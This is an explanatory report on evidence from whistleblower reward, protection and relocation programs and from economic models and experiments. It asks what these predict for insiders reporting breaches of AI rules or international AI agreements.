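# Whether protection and rewards make insiders report violations: the evidence and what it predicts for AI

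## How reporting programs work and what would count as evidence

Governments often turn to insiders to uncover hidden wrongdoing. They pay insiders who report, forbid employers to punish them, keep their names secret, shorten their prison sentences, or relocate them and their families to a safe place. Relocation usually comes with residence and an income, and sometimes a new identity. Would a credible offer of relocation lead insiders to report that a company or state is breaking an AI rule or an international agreement on AI?

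A verification body, an organization that would check whether the parties keep such an agreement, could not watch every data center and ministry, but insiders could tell it where to look. An insider here is anyone who knows of a violation from working in or belonging to the organization that commits it. Lab insiders are at companies that develop advanced AI, and state insiders are in government, military or state-controlled programs. There is no record of a relocation offer to such people, so the evidence has to come from programs that governments built against fraud, corporate misconduct and organized crime. Four of these programs matter most, and they differ a good deal in what they require of insiders and what they offer in return.

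### What an insider does and receives

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets in the United States, has run a reward program since Congress created it in 2010. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–6*, an insider's tip must be voluntary, come from the insider's own knowledge or analysis, and be new to the SEC. Staff then decide whether to investigate. If the information leads to a successful case in which the offender has to pay more than $1 million, the SEC must give the reporter between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects. If a court orders a firm to pay $20 million but the SEC recovers only $5 million, the award is between $500,000 and $1.5 million. In one case in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a reporter had explained complicated transactions to staff and identified key witnesses but received nothing, because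 the SEC had collected nothing when it issued its order.

Within the range, the SEC raises an award for important information, for help during the investigation and for using the firm's own compliance system first. It lowers an award if the reporter waited too long to report or took part in the misconduct. A reporter convicted of a crime connected to the case cannot receive an award. Reporters can stay anonymous by filing through a lawyer, but must give their names before they are paid. The SEC must keep a reporter's identity confidential unless it has to disclose it to a defendant in a public proceeding, though it may share the information with prosecutors and foreign authorities. An employee who loses a job over a tip can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

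Even when the law keeps a reporter's name secret, the firm can usually work out who reported it, because few people had access to the information and most reporters had already complained internally (Spagnolo and Nyreröd 2019, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*).

The False Claims Act asks for more than a tip. Congress passed it in 1863 against suppliers who cheated the Union Army, and it covers fraud against the federal government generally. Here the insider goes to court and files a qui tam suit, a lawsuit that a private person brings on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, divide the process into five steps:

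1. The reporter files the complaint under seal, so that the government knows of it and the accused firm does not, and hands over substantially all the evidence.
2. The Justice Department investigates, as it must according to the US Department of Justice's *FCA Primer* (2011). The seal lasts 60 days at first, but courts grant extensions, and most cases stay sealed for about two years.
3. The department decides whether to join. It does so in roughly a quarter of cases.
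4. The case goes forward, with the department in charge if it has joined. If it has not, the reporter may carry on alone.
5. The case ends, with a settlement or without one.

The reporter's share under the U.S. Code's *§ 3730* is normally 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it stays out. The higher share comes with more risk, since a reporter who sues alone has to finance the case and may have to pay the defendant's legal fees if the claim was clearly frivolous. Judges can cut the share of someone who planned the fraud, and a reporter convicted for a role in it gets nothing. Employees have the same remedies against retaliation as under the SEC program, but the seal hides a reporter's name only temporarily.

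The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to make reporting safe but does not provide for payment. Private employers with 50 or more workers must run a confidential internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Each state must also designate outside authorities, and a worker may go to them directly. A worker may also go public if those channels fail to act in time, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger, such as a risk of irreversible damage.

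In return, the worker gets protection that makes retaliation easier to prove. Normally an employee who claims retaliation must show that the report caused the dismissal. Spagnolo and Nyreröd note that courts often find this link hard to establish, since employers can describe the reporter as a poor performer. Under the Directive, the employee only has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm, and the employer must prove that it had a justified reason for what it did. Employment contracts cannot waive these rights. Member states may give reporters financial assistance during legal proceedings, but the Directive entitles no one to a reward. All 27 member states have passed laws to implement the Directive, though Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) rates none of them fully compliant.

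Italy's program is for a different kind of insider, the collaborator of justice, who belongs to a criminal group and gives evidence against it in return for leniency and protection. *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2013) traces the program to two decrees of 1991. One gave full or partial amnesty to mafia members whose information led to further prosecutions or exposed the officials who helped the mafia. The other set up physical protection, including relocation, for people whose evidence put them in danger. Usually a member comes under investigation, faces a long sentence, agrees to talk, and then receives a lighter sentence, protection and a new home elsewhere. Few mafiosi cooperated before the 1990s and more than a thousand did afterwards, but Acconcia and colleagues observe that accomplices rarely came forward before they were under investigation.

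The table compares the four offers and the people they are meant for. "Innocent employee" means someone who saw the violation but took no part in it, "accomplice" means someone who took part, and "outsider" means someone who learned of it but does not work for the offender.

| | SEC program | False Claims Act | EU Directive | Italy, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent employee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not the target |
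| Accomplice | Yes, at a reduced award; none after conviction | Yes, at a reduced share for planners; none after conviction | Yes, but still liable for the breach itself | The main target |
| Outsider | Yes, with original information or analysis | Yes | Only with a work-related link, such as a supplier | Not the target |
| Money | 10–30% of sanctions collected | 15–30% of proceeds | No reward; states may assist | No share of recoveries |
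| Job protection | Reinstatement, double back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay | Ban on retaliation; employer must justify harm | Not relevant |
| Secrecy | Anonymous filing through a lawyer; name disclosed before payment | Temporary, while the seal lasts | Duty of confidentiality, with exceptions for investigations and trials | Hidden whereabouts, but testimony in court |
| Leniency | None | None | Only for the disclosure itself | Full or partial amnesty |
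| Relocation | None | None | None | Yes |

Only one of these programs offers relocation, and it does so together with leniency for people who would otherwise go to prison. Most lab insiders would have no prison sentence to reduce, and an engineer who has merely noticed that an employer exceeded a legal limit can stay silent at little risk. The two American programs pay rewards from money taken from the offender, but a state that breaches an AI agreement might never be fined, leaving no money for a reward.

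The first three programs cover state insiders poorly. The Directive does not affect national rules on classified information or member states' responsibility for national security. Under the False Claims Act, a soldier cannot bring a qui tam suit against another member of the armed forces over matters arising from the soldier's service. The SEC may not pay awards to employees of law enforcement organizations or of the relevant regulators.

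### Why tip counts prove little

Supporters of reward programs like to cite the number of tips. The trouble is that nobody knows how many violations there were to report. Write *V* for the number of violations, *p* for the chance that someone reports any one of them, and *N* for reports that concern no real violation. Then, if each violation draws at most one report,

tips = *p* × *V* + *N*.

An agency sees only the total number of tips, which can fall even when a reward program works. In an invented example, there are 1,000 violations a year, each with a 5 percent chance of being reported, and 200 baseless reports, so the agency receives 250 tips. A new reward doubles the chance of a report to 10 percent and deters would-be offenders, cutting violations to 400. The agency now receives 40 genuine tips and the same 200 baseless ones, or 240 in all, although the program has prevented 600 violations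 and made insiders twice as likely to report. Conversely, if violations double to 2,000 and the chance of a report stays at 5 percent, the count rises to 300, which could be mistaken for success.

Tip counts can be very noisy. The SEC received roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and attributed about 12,000 of them to two people. Without that pair's filings, most of the apparent growth in tips between 2022 and 2024 also disappears, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. The National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* reports about 26,000 tips for fiscal 2026, and Jarvis's *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (2026) reports that lawyers who represent whistleblowers attribute a surge of tips to artificial intelligence. If part of the reason is that software makes tips easier to write, the count will rise even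 if there are no more violations and employees are no more willing to report them.

Publicity further complicates the evidence. Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe an Israeli tax hotline launched in February 2013 with a reward program and a large media campaign. The tax authority processed around 250 reports that year and paid two rewards. Judged by its tips, the program nearly failed, but tax collections rose significantly in sectors with a high risk of avoidance. Amir and colleagues, who studied the launch, attributed the rise to deterrence, with people paying because they feared being reported. That explanation is plausible, but the hotline, reward and campaign began together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

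Often there is no usable count of reports. Dey and colleagues note that researchers normally cannot see the tips that agencies receive and have to rely on subsets, such as cases that reached the press. The European Commission left how the Directive works in practice out of its implementation report because it lacked meaningful information. The *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee, calls for systematic data on procedures and outcomes.

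### Comparisons that can isolate an effect

When *V* is unknown, researchers can compare two groups in which it probably changed in the same way, only one of which got the new incentive. A natural experiment makes this comparison using an outside event, such as a court ruling, that changed incentives for some people and not for others. The event's cause must be unrelated to changes in *V*. If a government introduces rewards because fraud is rising rapidly, fraud and rewards rise together, and a comparison cannot separate the effect of the rewards from the rise in fraud.

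The standard calculation, called difference-in-differences, takes the change over time in the affected group and subtracts the change in the unaffected group. In a hypothetical example, food inspectors in two provinces, North and South, record only reports that turn out to be true. A court in North doubles the reward for reporting unsafe food, and nothing changes in South.

| True reports per year | Before | After | Change |
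|---|---|---|---|
| North (reward doubled) | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| South (no change) | 30 | 42 | +12 |
| Difference | | | +8 |

The better estimate of the reward's effect is eight extra reports. A simple before-and-after comparison would give 20, but South gained 12 without any reward, perhaps because a food scandal made everyone more alert.

That estimate assumes that North would have followed the same trend as South had the court not ruled. Nobody can observe this, so researchers test it indirectly by checking whether reporting in the two provinces moved in parallel in earlier years. Leakage can also distort the estimate. If a worker whose employer operates in both provinces now files in North to get the bigger reward, South loses a report and North gains one, so the estimated effect grows even though the total number of reports is unchanged.

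Dey and colleagues used this logic to study the False Claims Act. American appeals courts bind only the lower courts in their own circuit, a group of judicial districts, and three rulings between 1994 and 2007 made qui tam suits more lucrative in particular circuits. Randomly selected panels of three judges hear such appeals, so the timing of a ruling is unlikely to reflect a local wave of fraud. Dey and colleagues regard this as close to a natural experiment. Because a reporter can sue wherever the firm does business, they also checked whether suits had moved to the affected circuits, and found no drop in lawsuits in the unaffected courts. The design can measure how a somewhat larger payment affects people who could already claim one. It cannot show how anyone responds to a first offer of money, let alone an offer of a new life abroad.

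### Volume, quality, timing and deterrence

A program can do well on one outcome and badly on another, so it helps to consider four separately. Volume is the number of reports. For the reasons above, it counts as evidence only in a comparison, such as the one between North and South.

Tip quality is how likely a report is to be true, new and useful to investigators. Dey and colleagues measure it by how long the Justice Department investigates a lawsuit, whether it joins, and whether the case settles. Fewer than 30 percent of the suits in their sample settled, which they take to mean that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. These are reasonable indirect measures, but they also depend on the prosecutors, since an office with few lawyers will join fewer cases even when the reports are good.

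Timing is how early a report arrives. Congress created the SEC program to draw out "specific, timely and credible information", according to the SEC's online notice *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. In fiscal 2025, the SEC cut eight awards because the reporter had delayed without good reason. A late tip about financial fraud can still help recover money, but one about some breaches of an AI agreement may be worth very little, because a finished model can be copied and a fine will not undo the training run.

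Deterrence occurs when would-be violators hold back because they expect to be reported. It is the main purpose of many programs and the hardest outcome to observe, because the violations never happen. Researchers look for signs of it in records that exist whether or not anyone reports, as Amir and colleagues did with Israeli tax receipts. A secret training run leaves no comparable record, so a verification body could find it very hard to tell whether its offer had deterred violators or had not reached anyone who knew of a violation.

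## What economic models predict about when insiders report

An offer brings in a new report only if it changes what some insider decides to do. Economists treat that decision as a comparison of expected gains and losses, which makes it possible to see what a reward, a ban on dismissal or a new home abroad would alter. In a simple version, an insider reports if

*q* × *A* + *M* > (1 − *s*) × *r* × *L* + *K*.

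The left side contains the gains. *A* is the size of the award and *q* is the chance of getting it. *M* is the moral satisfaction of reporting, measured as the money the insider would give up for it, and it is negative for someone who sees reporting as betrayal. The right side contains the costs. The chance that the employer or government identifies and punishes the reporter is *r*, the loss that follows is *L*, and the share of that loss that the program removes is *s*. *K* is the cost of using the program. For a tip, it may be a few hours and a lawyer's fee, but for relocation it includes interrupting a career, learning a new language and leaving relatives behind.

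The American reward programs raise *q* × *A*, bans on retaliation raise *s*, and confidentiality lowers *r*. Leniency for an accomplice adds another gain to the left side, as in the model of mafia leniency that Acconcia and colleagues use. Relocation raises *s*, but it also raises *K* and can push *r* close to 1, because colleagues will notice who has disappeared.

### Two insiders, five offers

Two hypothetical insiders are deciding whether to report a violation. An engineer knows that her employer falsifies safety records. Reporting it would be worth $50,000 to her, but she sees a 50 percent chance that managers will identify and punish her, costing her $800,000 in earnings. An official knows that his ministry runs a forbidden program. Reporting it would be worth $1 million to him, and he sees the same 50 percent chance of punishment, but his would be prison, which he counts as a $10 million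 loss. Each would spend $10,000 on legal advice.

Suppose the reward is a 10 percent chance of $3 million. Job protection removes half of the engineer's loss but none of the official's, because a ban on dismissal does not prevent imprisonment. Relocation removes 95 percent of either loss, costs the person $300,000 instead of the legal fee, and ensures that the employer learns who reported. The table gives the two sides of the inequality in thousands of dollars.

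| Offer | Engineer: gain | Engineer: cost | Official: gain | Official: cost | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 410 | 1,000 | 5,010 | Nobody |
| Reward | 350 | 410 | 1,300 | 5,010 | Nobody |
| Job protection | 50 | 210 | 1,000 | 5,010 | Nobody |
| Reward and job protection | 350 | 210 | 1,300 | 5,010 | Engineer |
| Relocation | 50 | 340 | 1,000 | 800 | Official |

Neither the reward nor the job protection is enough on its own to make the engineer report, but the two together are. A study of either one alone could therefore find no effect on people like her, even though both measures together would lead them to report. Relocation lowers her cost of reporting only from $410,000 to $340,000, because it replaces a possible career loss with a certain move abroad. It lowers the official's cost by more than $4 million.

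Small rewards may also be too low to offset what insiders expect to lose by reporting. Spagnolo and Nyreröd looked at programs that pay informants who expose price-fixing cartels. In 2019 Hungary paid 1 percent of the fine, up to about €160,000, the United Kingdom paid at most £100,000, and Pakistan's limit was around €10,000. They thought rewards of that size were highly unlikely to increase reporting, given what informants usually lose to retaliation. In the United Kingdom, Pakistan and South Korea, the authority could also choose not to pay, which lowers *q*.

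The inequality depends on strong assumptions. It treats a 10 percent chance of $3 million as worth $300,000, but most people would accept a smaller certain sum instead, and a cautious person would also consider a 50 percent chance of ruin more than half as bad as certain ruin. It uses the insider's own guesses about *q* and *r*, which may be far off. It assumes that money does not weaken the moral motive. It also covers only one person deciding alone, though an engineer with ten colleagues who know the same facts may wait for one of them to go first.

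### How volume can rise while quality falls

The inequality also applies to insiders at innocent firms. Some misread what they saw, and others hope a report will protect them from a dismissal they expect for other reasons. The economists Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider modeled the second motive and tested it in an experiment described in the next section. Anything that makes reporting safer will lead some of these people to report, along with the insiders it was meant for.

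Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 firms break a rule. Without protection, someone reports 10 percent of the guilty firms and 0.5 percent of the innocent ones. Protection raises these figures to 30 percent and 3 percent.

| | Before protection | After protection |
|---|---|---|
| True reports (200 guilty firms) | 20 | 60 |
| False reports (9,800 innocent firms) | 49 | 294 |
| All reports | 69 | 354 |
| Share that are true | 29% | 17% |

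True reports triple, but false ones rise sixfold, and there are so many innocent firms that the share of reports that are true falls from about 29 to about 17 percent. Whether the authority is better off depends on how many reports it can check. If it can check all 354, it finds 60 violators instead of the 20 it found before. If it has staff to check only 69 and picks them at random, it now finds about 12. Sorting the reports well would help, for example by checking those with documents first.

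The result also depends heavily on how common violations are. With the same reporting rates and 20 percent of firms guilty, about 71 percent of reports would be true even after protection. Nan, Tang and Zhang (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Whistleblowing bounties and informational effects*, using a formal model of a regulator, a firm and an imperfectly informed insider. They found that a regulator should encourage more reporting where it already has stronger reason to suspect fraud and where insiders know more. HKUST (2024), where the research was done, gives fraud-prone firms and economic booms as examples.

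In their model, a larger bounty makes each report a weaker sign of fraud, because people with less useful information come forward, but it makes silence a stronger sign of innocence. Likewise, among the invented firms that nobody reported, the guilty share fell from 1.8 percent before protection to 1.5 percent after. For a verification body, silence from a well-informed workforce with a good offer would therefore be some evidence of compliance. This holds only if the workers have heard of the offer and believe it, which the model assumes.

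Penalties are the obvious remedy for false reports. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, a discussion paper, models them together with rewards and court errors. According to its abstract, fraudulent reports have not been a major problem for several American programs. In the model, severe retaliation calls for larger rewards and tougher penalties for lying. This works only if courts are accurate enough, since an honest insider who fears that a judge will wrongly find the report fraudulent has another reason not to report.

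### How large a reward should be

Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest award that would persuade an insider:

*A* > [(1 − *s*) × *r* × *L* + *K* − *M*] / *q*.

With no other help, the engineer needs an award of more than $3.6 million. Job protection brings that down to $1.6 million. Without protection, the amount doubles to $7.2 million if her chance of getting an award drops from 10 to 5 percent. The official would need more than $40 million if nobody offered to relocate him.

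The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, looks for the lowest reward a government can pay and still deter violations. In his model, as in the rearranged inequality, the reward must be larger when insiders have more to lose by reporting and when true reports often fail, perhaps because an agency has too many cases. He suggests that a young employee at a start-up may need a larger reward than a car worker close to retirement, because the younger one has more of a career to lose. He points out that the regulations that guided American agencies in setting awards included none of the factors in his model.

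Givati also found that minor violations can require larger rewards than serious ones. A firm that cares only about money breaks the law if its gain exceeds the chance of punishment times the sanction. If a violation earns the firm $2 million and carries a $10 million sanction, a 20 percent chance of punishment is enough to deter it. If a lesser violation earns $1 million but carries a sanction of only $2 million, deterring it takes a 50 percent chance of punishment, which requires a higher reward.

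In Givati's model, the best reward is higher when false reports are more likely to succeed. If innocent firms have a 10 percent chance of punishment anyway, obeying the law gives them less of an advantage, so guilty firms' chance of punishment in the first example has to rise from 20 to 30 percent to make up for it. This argument depends on higher rewards increasing true reports more than false ones. In the example of the 10,000 firms, reporting rose by 20 percentage points at guilty firms and by 2.5 points at innocent ones. If true and false reports led to sanctions equally often, the firms would have had a stronger reason to obey the law, even though the average report had become less reliable.

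By contrast, in the earlier *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016), the best reward does not consistently rise or fall as the insider stands to lose more by reporting, or as the risk of false reports grows. The later article assumes the government will use rewards to deter violations and looks for the cheapest way to do so. The earlier one also compares rewards with hiring police and investigators, and finds that rewards do better than police when the risk of a false report is small.

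In both models the violator is calculating and has a good idea of the odds. Deterrence also fails if the sanction is smaller than the gain, even when punishment is certain. Spagnolo's 2004 model of cartels has a similar condition. As Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe it, the model shows that using the other members' fines to reward the first member who confesses could deter every cartel without inspections, provided that the fines are large enough. A state that never pays a fine would not meet that condition.

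### When the authority's response exposes the reporter

The inequality has *r* as a fixed number, but the authority partly controls it. If inspectors visit a firm only after a report, the managers can infer from the visit that somebody talked. If only three people knew of the violation, the managers can punish all three.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*. An authority wants to act on reports it cannot verify, and the violator can credibly threaten to retaliate against the insider if the authority intervenes. The more closely interventions follow reports, the more precisely the violator can target insiders who report, so an authority that responds too readily receives no reports.

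For example, suppose an inspection costs a guilty firm $10 million, and punishing its insiders costs it another $5 million in lost staff and lawsuits. The managers announce that they will punish the insiders after any inspection, a threat harsh enough to keep everyone quiet.

If inspectors come only after reports, managers who keep insiders silent face no inspections and never have to carry out their threat, so intimidation costs them nothing. Now suppose the authority also inspects 20 percent of the firms it has heard nothing from. The managers have to punish people after those inspections too, or nobody will believe the threat next time. Intimidation now has an expected cost of 20 percent of $15 million, or $3 million.

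The managers compare this with the cost of making no threat and letting the insider report. If the authority inspects after every report, that cost is $10 million, and they still prefer to threaten. If it inspects after only 29 percent of reports, the cost is $2.9 million, and they are slightly better off leaving the insider alone. The authority then hears from insiders, while the guilty firm faces almost the same expected cost as before. An inspection also reveals less about whether someone reported. If managers thought there was a 20 percent chance that someone had, an inspection would raise their estimate only to about 27 percent.

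So the authority has to sometimes act without a report and sometimes ignore one. The rates at which it does these are linked. If it inspected 40 percent of silent firms, intimidation would cost $6 million, and the authority could act on nearly 60 percent of reports.

To follow this policy, an authority needs the right to inspect without cause, the money to inspect often, and the discipline to leave a frightening report alone when that is the policy. The theory also assumes that reports come without proof, that the violator will carry out threats even when doing so hurts the violator too, and that the insider stays within the violator's reach. Relocating the insider before the inspection would put them out of reach, but relatives and colleagues who stayed behind would still be exposed.

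### When managers stop sharing information

Employers can also respond to a reward program before anyone reports, by withholding information from workers. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* summarizes a model of this by accounting researchers Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan. In the model, a manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell a worker, who can either fix it or report it to a regulator. With moderate rewards, the manager tells the worker, who usually fixes the defect and occasionally reports it. With very large rewards, the worker would be more likely to report the defect than fix it, so the manager doesn't tell the worker. As a result, there are fewer reports and the defect isn't fixed.

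Suppose that an early repair is worth $5 million to the firm and an outside report leaves it $20 million worse off. The firm then gains on average from telling the worker about a problem only if the chance of a report is below 20 percent. If a reward raises that chance from 5 to 15 percent, reports triple. Once the chance passes 20 percent, managers stop telling the worker about problems, so reports suddenly stop.

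Zheng's example is the blood-testing company Theranos, where the founder tightly controlled information about faulty devices and employees struggled to see how large the problem was. The example shows what secrecy can do, but it is no evidence that rewards cause secrecy, and the study uses no data. Related models differ on how much harm follows. In Nan's *Whistleblowing and Information System Design*, the manager designs the firm's early-warning system in advance, and a large enough reward can lead the manager to choose a biased one. In *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024) also find that stronger incentives make managers manipulate what they tell employees. In their model, though, leaks become more informative and misconduct falls, even if the firm can lose value.

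Large rewards may also affect what workers tell managers. Iwasaki (2025) models an employee who can warn the employer internally or report to the authorities for a reward. As the reward grows, the chance of an internal warning first rises and then falls to zero. An employee who stops a crime early by warning the employer gives up the reward but avoids the personal losses that come with an outside report (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, 2018). Once the reward is large enough, most employees would give up too much by warning the employer. The best reward in this model therefore balances preventing crimes through internal warnings against deterring them through outside reports.

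How far these warnings apply depends on who commits the violation. In Zheng and Nan's model, the manager finds a defect that workers do not know about. A manager who orders an illegal training run cannot hide the run from the engineers who carry it out, though they may not know it is illegal. Managers could divide the work so that few people see its full size, but that would slow the project, and none of these models includes that delay.

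## What laboratory and survey experiments found

The inequality treats the moral satisfaction of reporting, *M*, as fixed, but someone who would report out of conscience may dislike being paid for it. Experiments can test for such reactions because the researchers set up the violation and can see who kept silent and who lied. In survey experiments, researchers vary the details of an invented case, called a vignette, and respondents read it and say what they would do.

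### What payment did to reporting

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran 27 laboratory sessions with 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some students formed firms of one manager and two employees, and six in each session played the public. To build loyalty, each firm's members first did tasks together for shared earnings. Employees then solved sums to earn money for themselves and for a fund that the firm divided. The manager could double the fund by solving harder problems or by breaking the law, which took $1 from each member of the public. Employees shared in the proceeds of the violation, as real insiders often do.

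Each employee decided in advance whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public got nothing back. In some sessions, reporters also received $5, for a net gain of $2.50. Butler and colleagues also varied whether the public knew that the violation had cost them money, and whether the public could send the reporter a smiling, neutral or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees who were willing to report.

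| | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, messages | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no messages | 23% | 21% |
| Public aware of its loss, messages | 18% | 57% |

Across all eight groups, about 17 percent of employees would report without a reward and 46 percent with one. The increase was between 31 and 40 percentage points in three of the four rows. Each group had only 20 to 34 employees, so the exact size of the increases is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce increases that large.

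Critics of rewards worry that payment drives out other motives, which economists call crowding out. One such worry is that people who would have looked like heroes will look greedy if they are paid. Butler and colleagues found no sign of this. When the public knew of its loss, the prospect of messages increased reporting only if there was also a reward. Nobody sent a frowning face to a rewarded reporter, and 63 percent of all members of the public sent a smiling one. Butler and colleagues suggest that people may take a reward as a sign that reporting is the right thing to do.

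Moral crowding out could explain why the reward made no difference in the third row. Butler and colleagues speculate that employees feel a stronger duty to report when the victims know they have been harmed, and that money displaces this duty. But without a reward, reporting was hardly more common in that row than in the first (23 versus 19 percent), so there is little sign of a stronger duty. They did not design the experiment to test this explanation, and the row contains only 46 employees.

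The experiment provides little evidence about deterrence. Only 8 percent of the 103 managers broke the law. They did so less often when there were rewards, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment also could not measure false reports, because the employees' decisions applied only if the manager was guilty.

Butler and colleagues also review an experiment by Schmolke and Utikal (2016), who described the situation to participants without mentioning firms or crimes. One player could gain in a way that made the other players' payoffs more unequal. If the potential whistleblower reported this, the first player was punished and the original payoffs were restored. Schmolke and Utikal compared rewards for reporting with fines for staying silent, and found that even modest rewards made reporting more likely. Outside a laboratory, an authority can fine people for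 staying silent only if it later learns of the violation and can prove who knew. In a tax experiment by Breuer, larger rewards brought more reports of evasion, again with little evidence of crowding out.

### When payment backfires

Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, used survey scenarios to compare rewards, protection, liability and legal duties to report. In some cases, offering a reward reduced reporting.

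The inequality can produce this result if payment lowers *M*. Suppose being paid makes a report feel like a sale and removes a fifth of the moral satisfaction. The engineer from the earlier example, who valued reporting at $50,000, loses $10,000 of that value. The official, who valued it at $1 million, loses $200,000. A reward with an expected value of $100,000 then makes the engineer more willing to report and the official less willing. A reward with an expected value of $5,000 would discourage both.

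On this assumption, small payments are the most likely to backfire, because any payment reduces the moral satisfaction of reporting but only a large one makes up for the loss. The risk is greater when a violation provokes moral outrage, because the angriest people have the most satisfaction to lose. Many of them would also have reported without payment, so a reward can only do harm. Rewards are more likely to help when the violation is less outrageous, such as a breach of a technical reporting rule.

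The best evidence outside surveys that rewards can backfire comes from Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment with employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education. Fiorin asked them to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and randomly varied whether they were paid for reporting an absence and whether they expected their reports to have consequences. Some saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Fiorin attributes the negative effect of rewards to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others.

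Fiorin's results may differ from Butler and colleagues' partly because the reports hurt different people. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, employees reported a better-paid manager who had taken money from strangers, and the penalty was $7. Fiorin's employees reported coworkers for skipping work. An insider may feel less uneasy about a reward if the report would send a head of research to court than if it would put the whole team out of work.

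### Why protection brought more reports and worse ones

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied employees who might report in order to keep their jobs. Their 648 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. In each round:

1. An employer decided whether to break a rule, which brought in 50 points and harmed a third party who had no decisions to make.
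2. An employee decided whether to report the employer to a prosecutor.
3. The prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report, decided whether to pay for an investigation. If it exposed a violation, the employer lost 60 points.
4. The employer decided whether to replace the employee, who would then lose a wage of 40 points.

Half of the employees were more productive than a replacement. The other half were less productive, so employers had a reason to dismiss them whether or not they reported. Without protection, employers dismissed nearly all of the less productive employees. They also dismissed 30 percent of the more productive employees who had reported, compared with 1 percent of those who had not. The 30 percent rate is within the range of 6 to 38 percent that Near and Miceli (1996) found for retaliation against real whistleblowers.

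In another version, the employer could not dismiss anyone who had reported, whether or not the report was true. This rule resembles laws that protect anyone who reports with reasonable grounds for suspicion.

| | No protection | Every reporter protected |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees reporting a real violation | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees reporting a real violation | 76% | 97% |
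| Productive employees reporting an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees reporting an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Share of violations that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection led more employees to report real violations. But false reports rose faster, especially among employees who would otherwise have been dismissed. Prosecutors then investigated fewer reports, a larger share of violations went undetected, and employers broke the rule about as often as before.

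The prosecutors' payoffs explain part of their reaction. Investigating a guilty employer left them 10 points better off than doing nothing, and investigating an innocent one left them 20 points worse off. If *t* is the share of reports that are true, an investigation pays on average only if

10 × *t* > 20 × (1 − *t*),

which means that more than two-thirds of reports must be true. Without protection, 71 percent were, just enough to make investigating worthwhile. With protection the share was 58 percent, and a prosecutor who knew this and cared only about points would have ignored every report. Prosecutors still investigated 65 percent of them, perhaps because catching a violation also reduced the third party's loss, or because they did not know how many reports were false.

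Other authorities would have different thresholds. If a missed violation were ten times as bad as a wasted inspection, reports would be worth checking even if only one in ten were true. A verification body could be in that position if it had enough inspectors. But around four in ten employers in the experiment broke the rule. Where violations are rarer, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 firms, the same reporting behavior would produce a much smaller share of true reports.

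### Which rule for protection did better

Mechtenberg and colleagues also tested a stricter rule, under which reporters kept their jobs only if an investigation confirmed the violation. They compared it with a looser rule that required only an investigation, whatever its result.

| | Any investigation | Confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees reporting a real violation | 81% | 80% |
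| Unproductive employees reporting a real violation | 90% | 92% |
| Productive employees reporting an innocent employer | 27% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees reporting an innocent employer | 72% | 19% |
| Share of reports that were true | 54% | 76% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 79% | 79% |

The stricter rule removed most of the false reports and hardly any of the true ones. Employers also broke the rule less often. But prosecutors did not investigate a larger share of reports. Without any protection, they had investigated 93 percent, and reports under the stricter rule were even more reliable than those. False reports therefore cannot fully explain why prosecutors became less responsive. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are when reporters are protected.

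The stricter rule did better on tip quality and deterrence, but not on detection. An earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), was more positive, concluding that the rule led to fewer undetected violations and fewer unnecessary investigations. The 2020 version does not recommend the rule as a policy. In the laboratory, an investigation revealed the truth immediately and without error. Real reporters can wait years, like a German geriatric nurse who reported her employer truthfully and lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. An honest insider with incomplete evidence might not take that risk.

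Mechtenberg and colleagues then changed the labor market so that a replacement was no better than an unproductive employee, which left employers little reason to dismiss employees who kept quiet. Without protection, false reports almost disappeared, falling to about 5 percent of employees with innocent employers, but only about half of employees reported real violations. Protection raised reporting of real violations to more than 90 percent. It also lowered the violation rate among employers with unproductive employees from 50 to 32 percent, the clearest sign of deterrence in any of their comparisons of protection with no protection. Prosecutors again investigated fewer reports with protection, 65 percent instead of 94.

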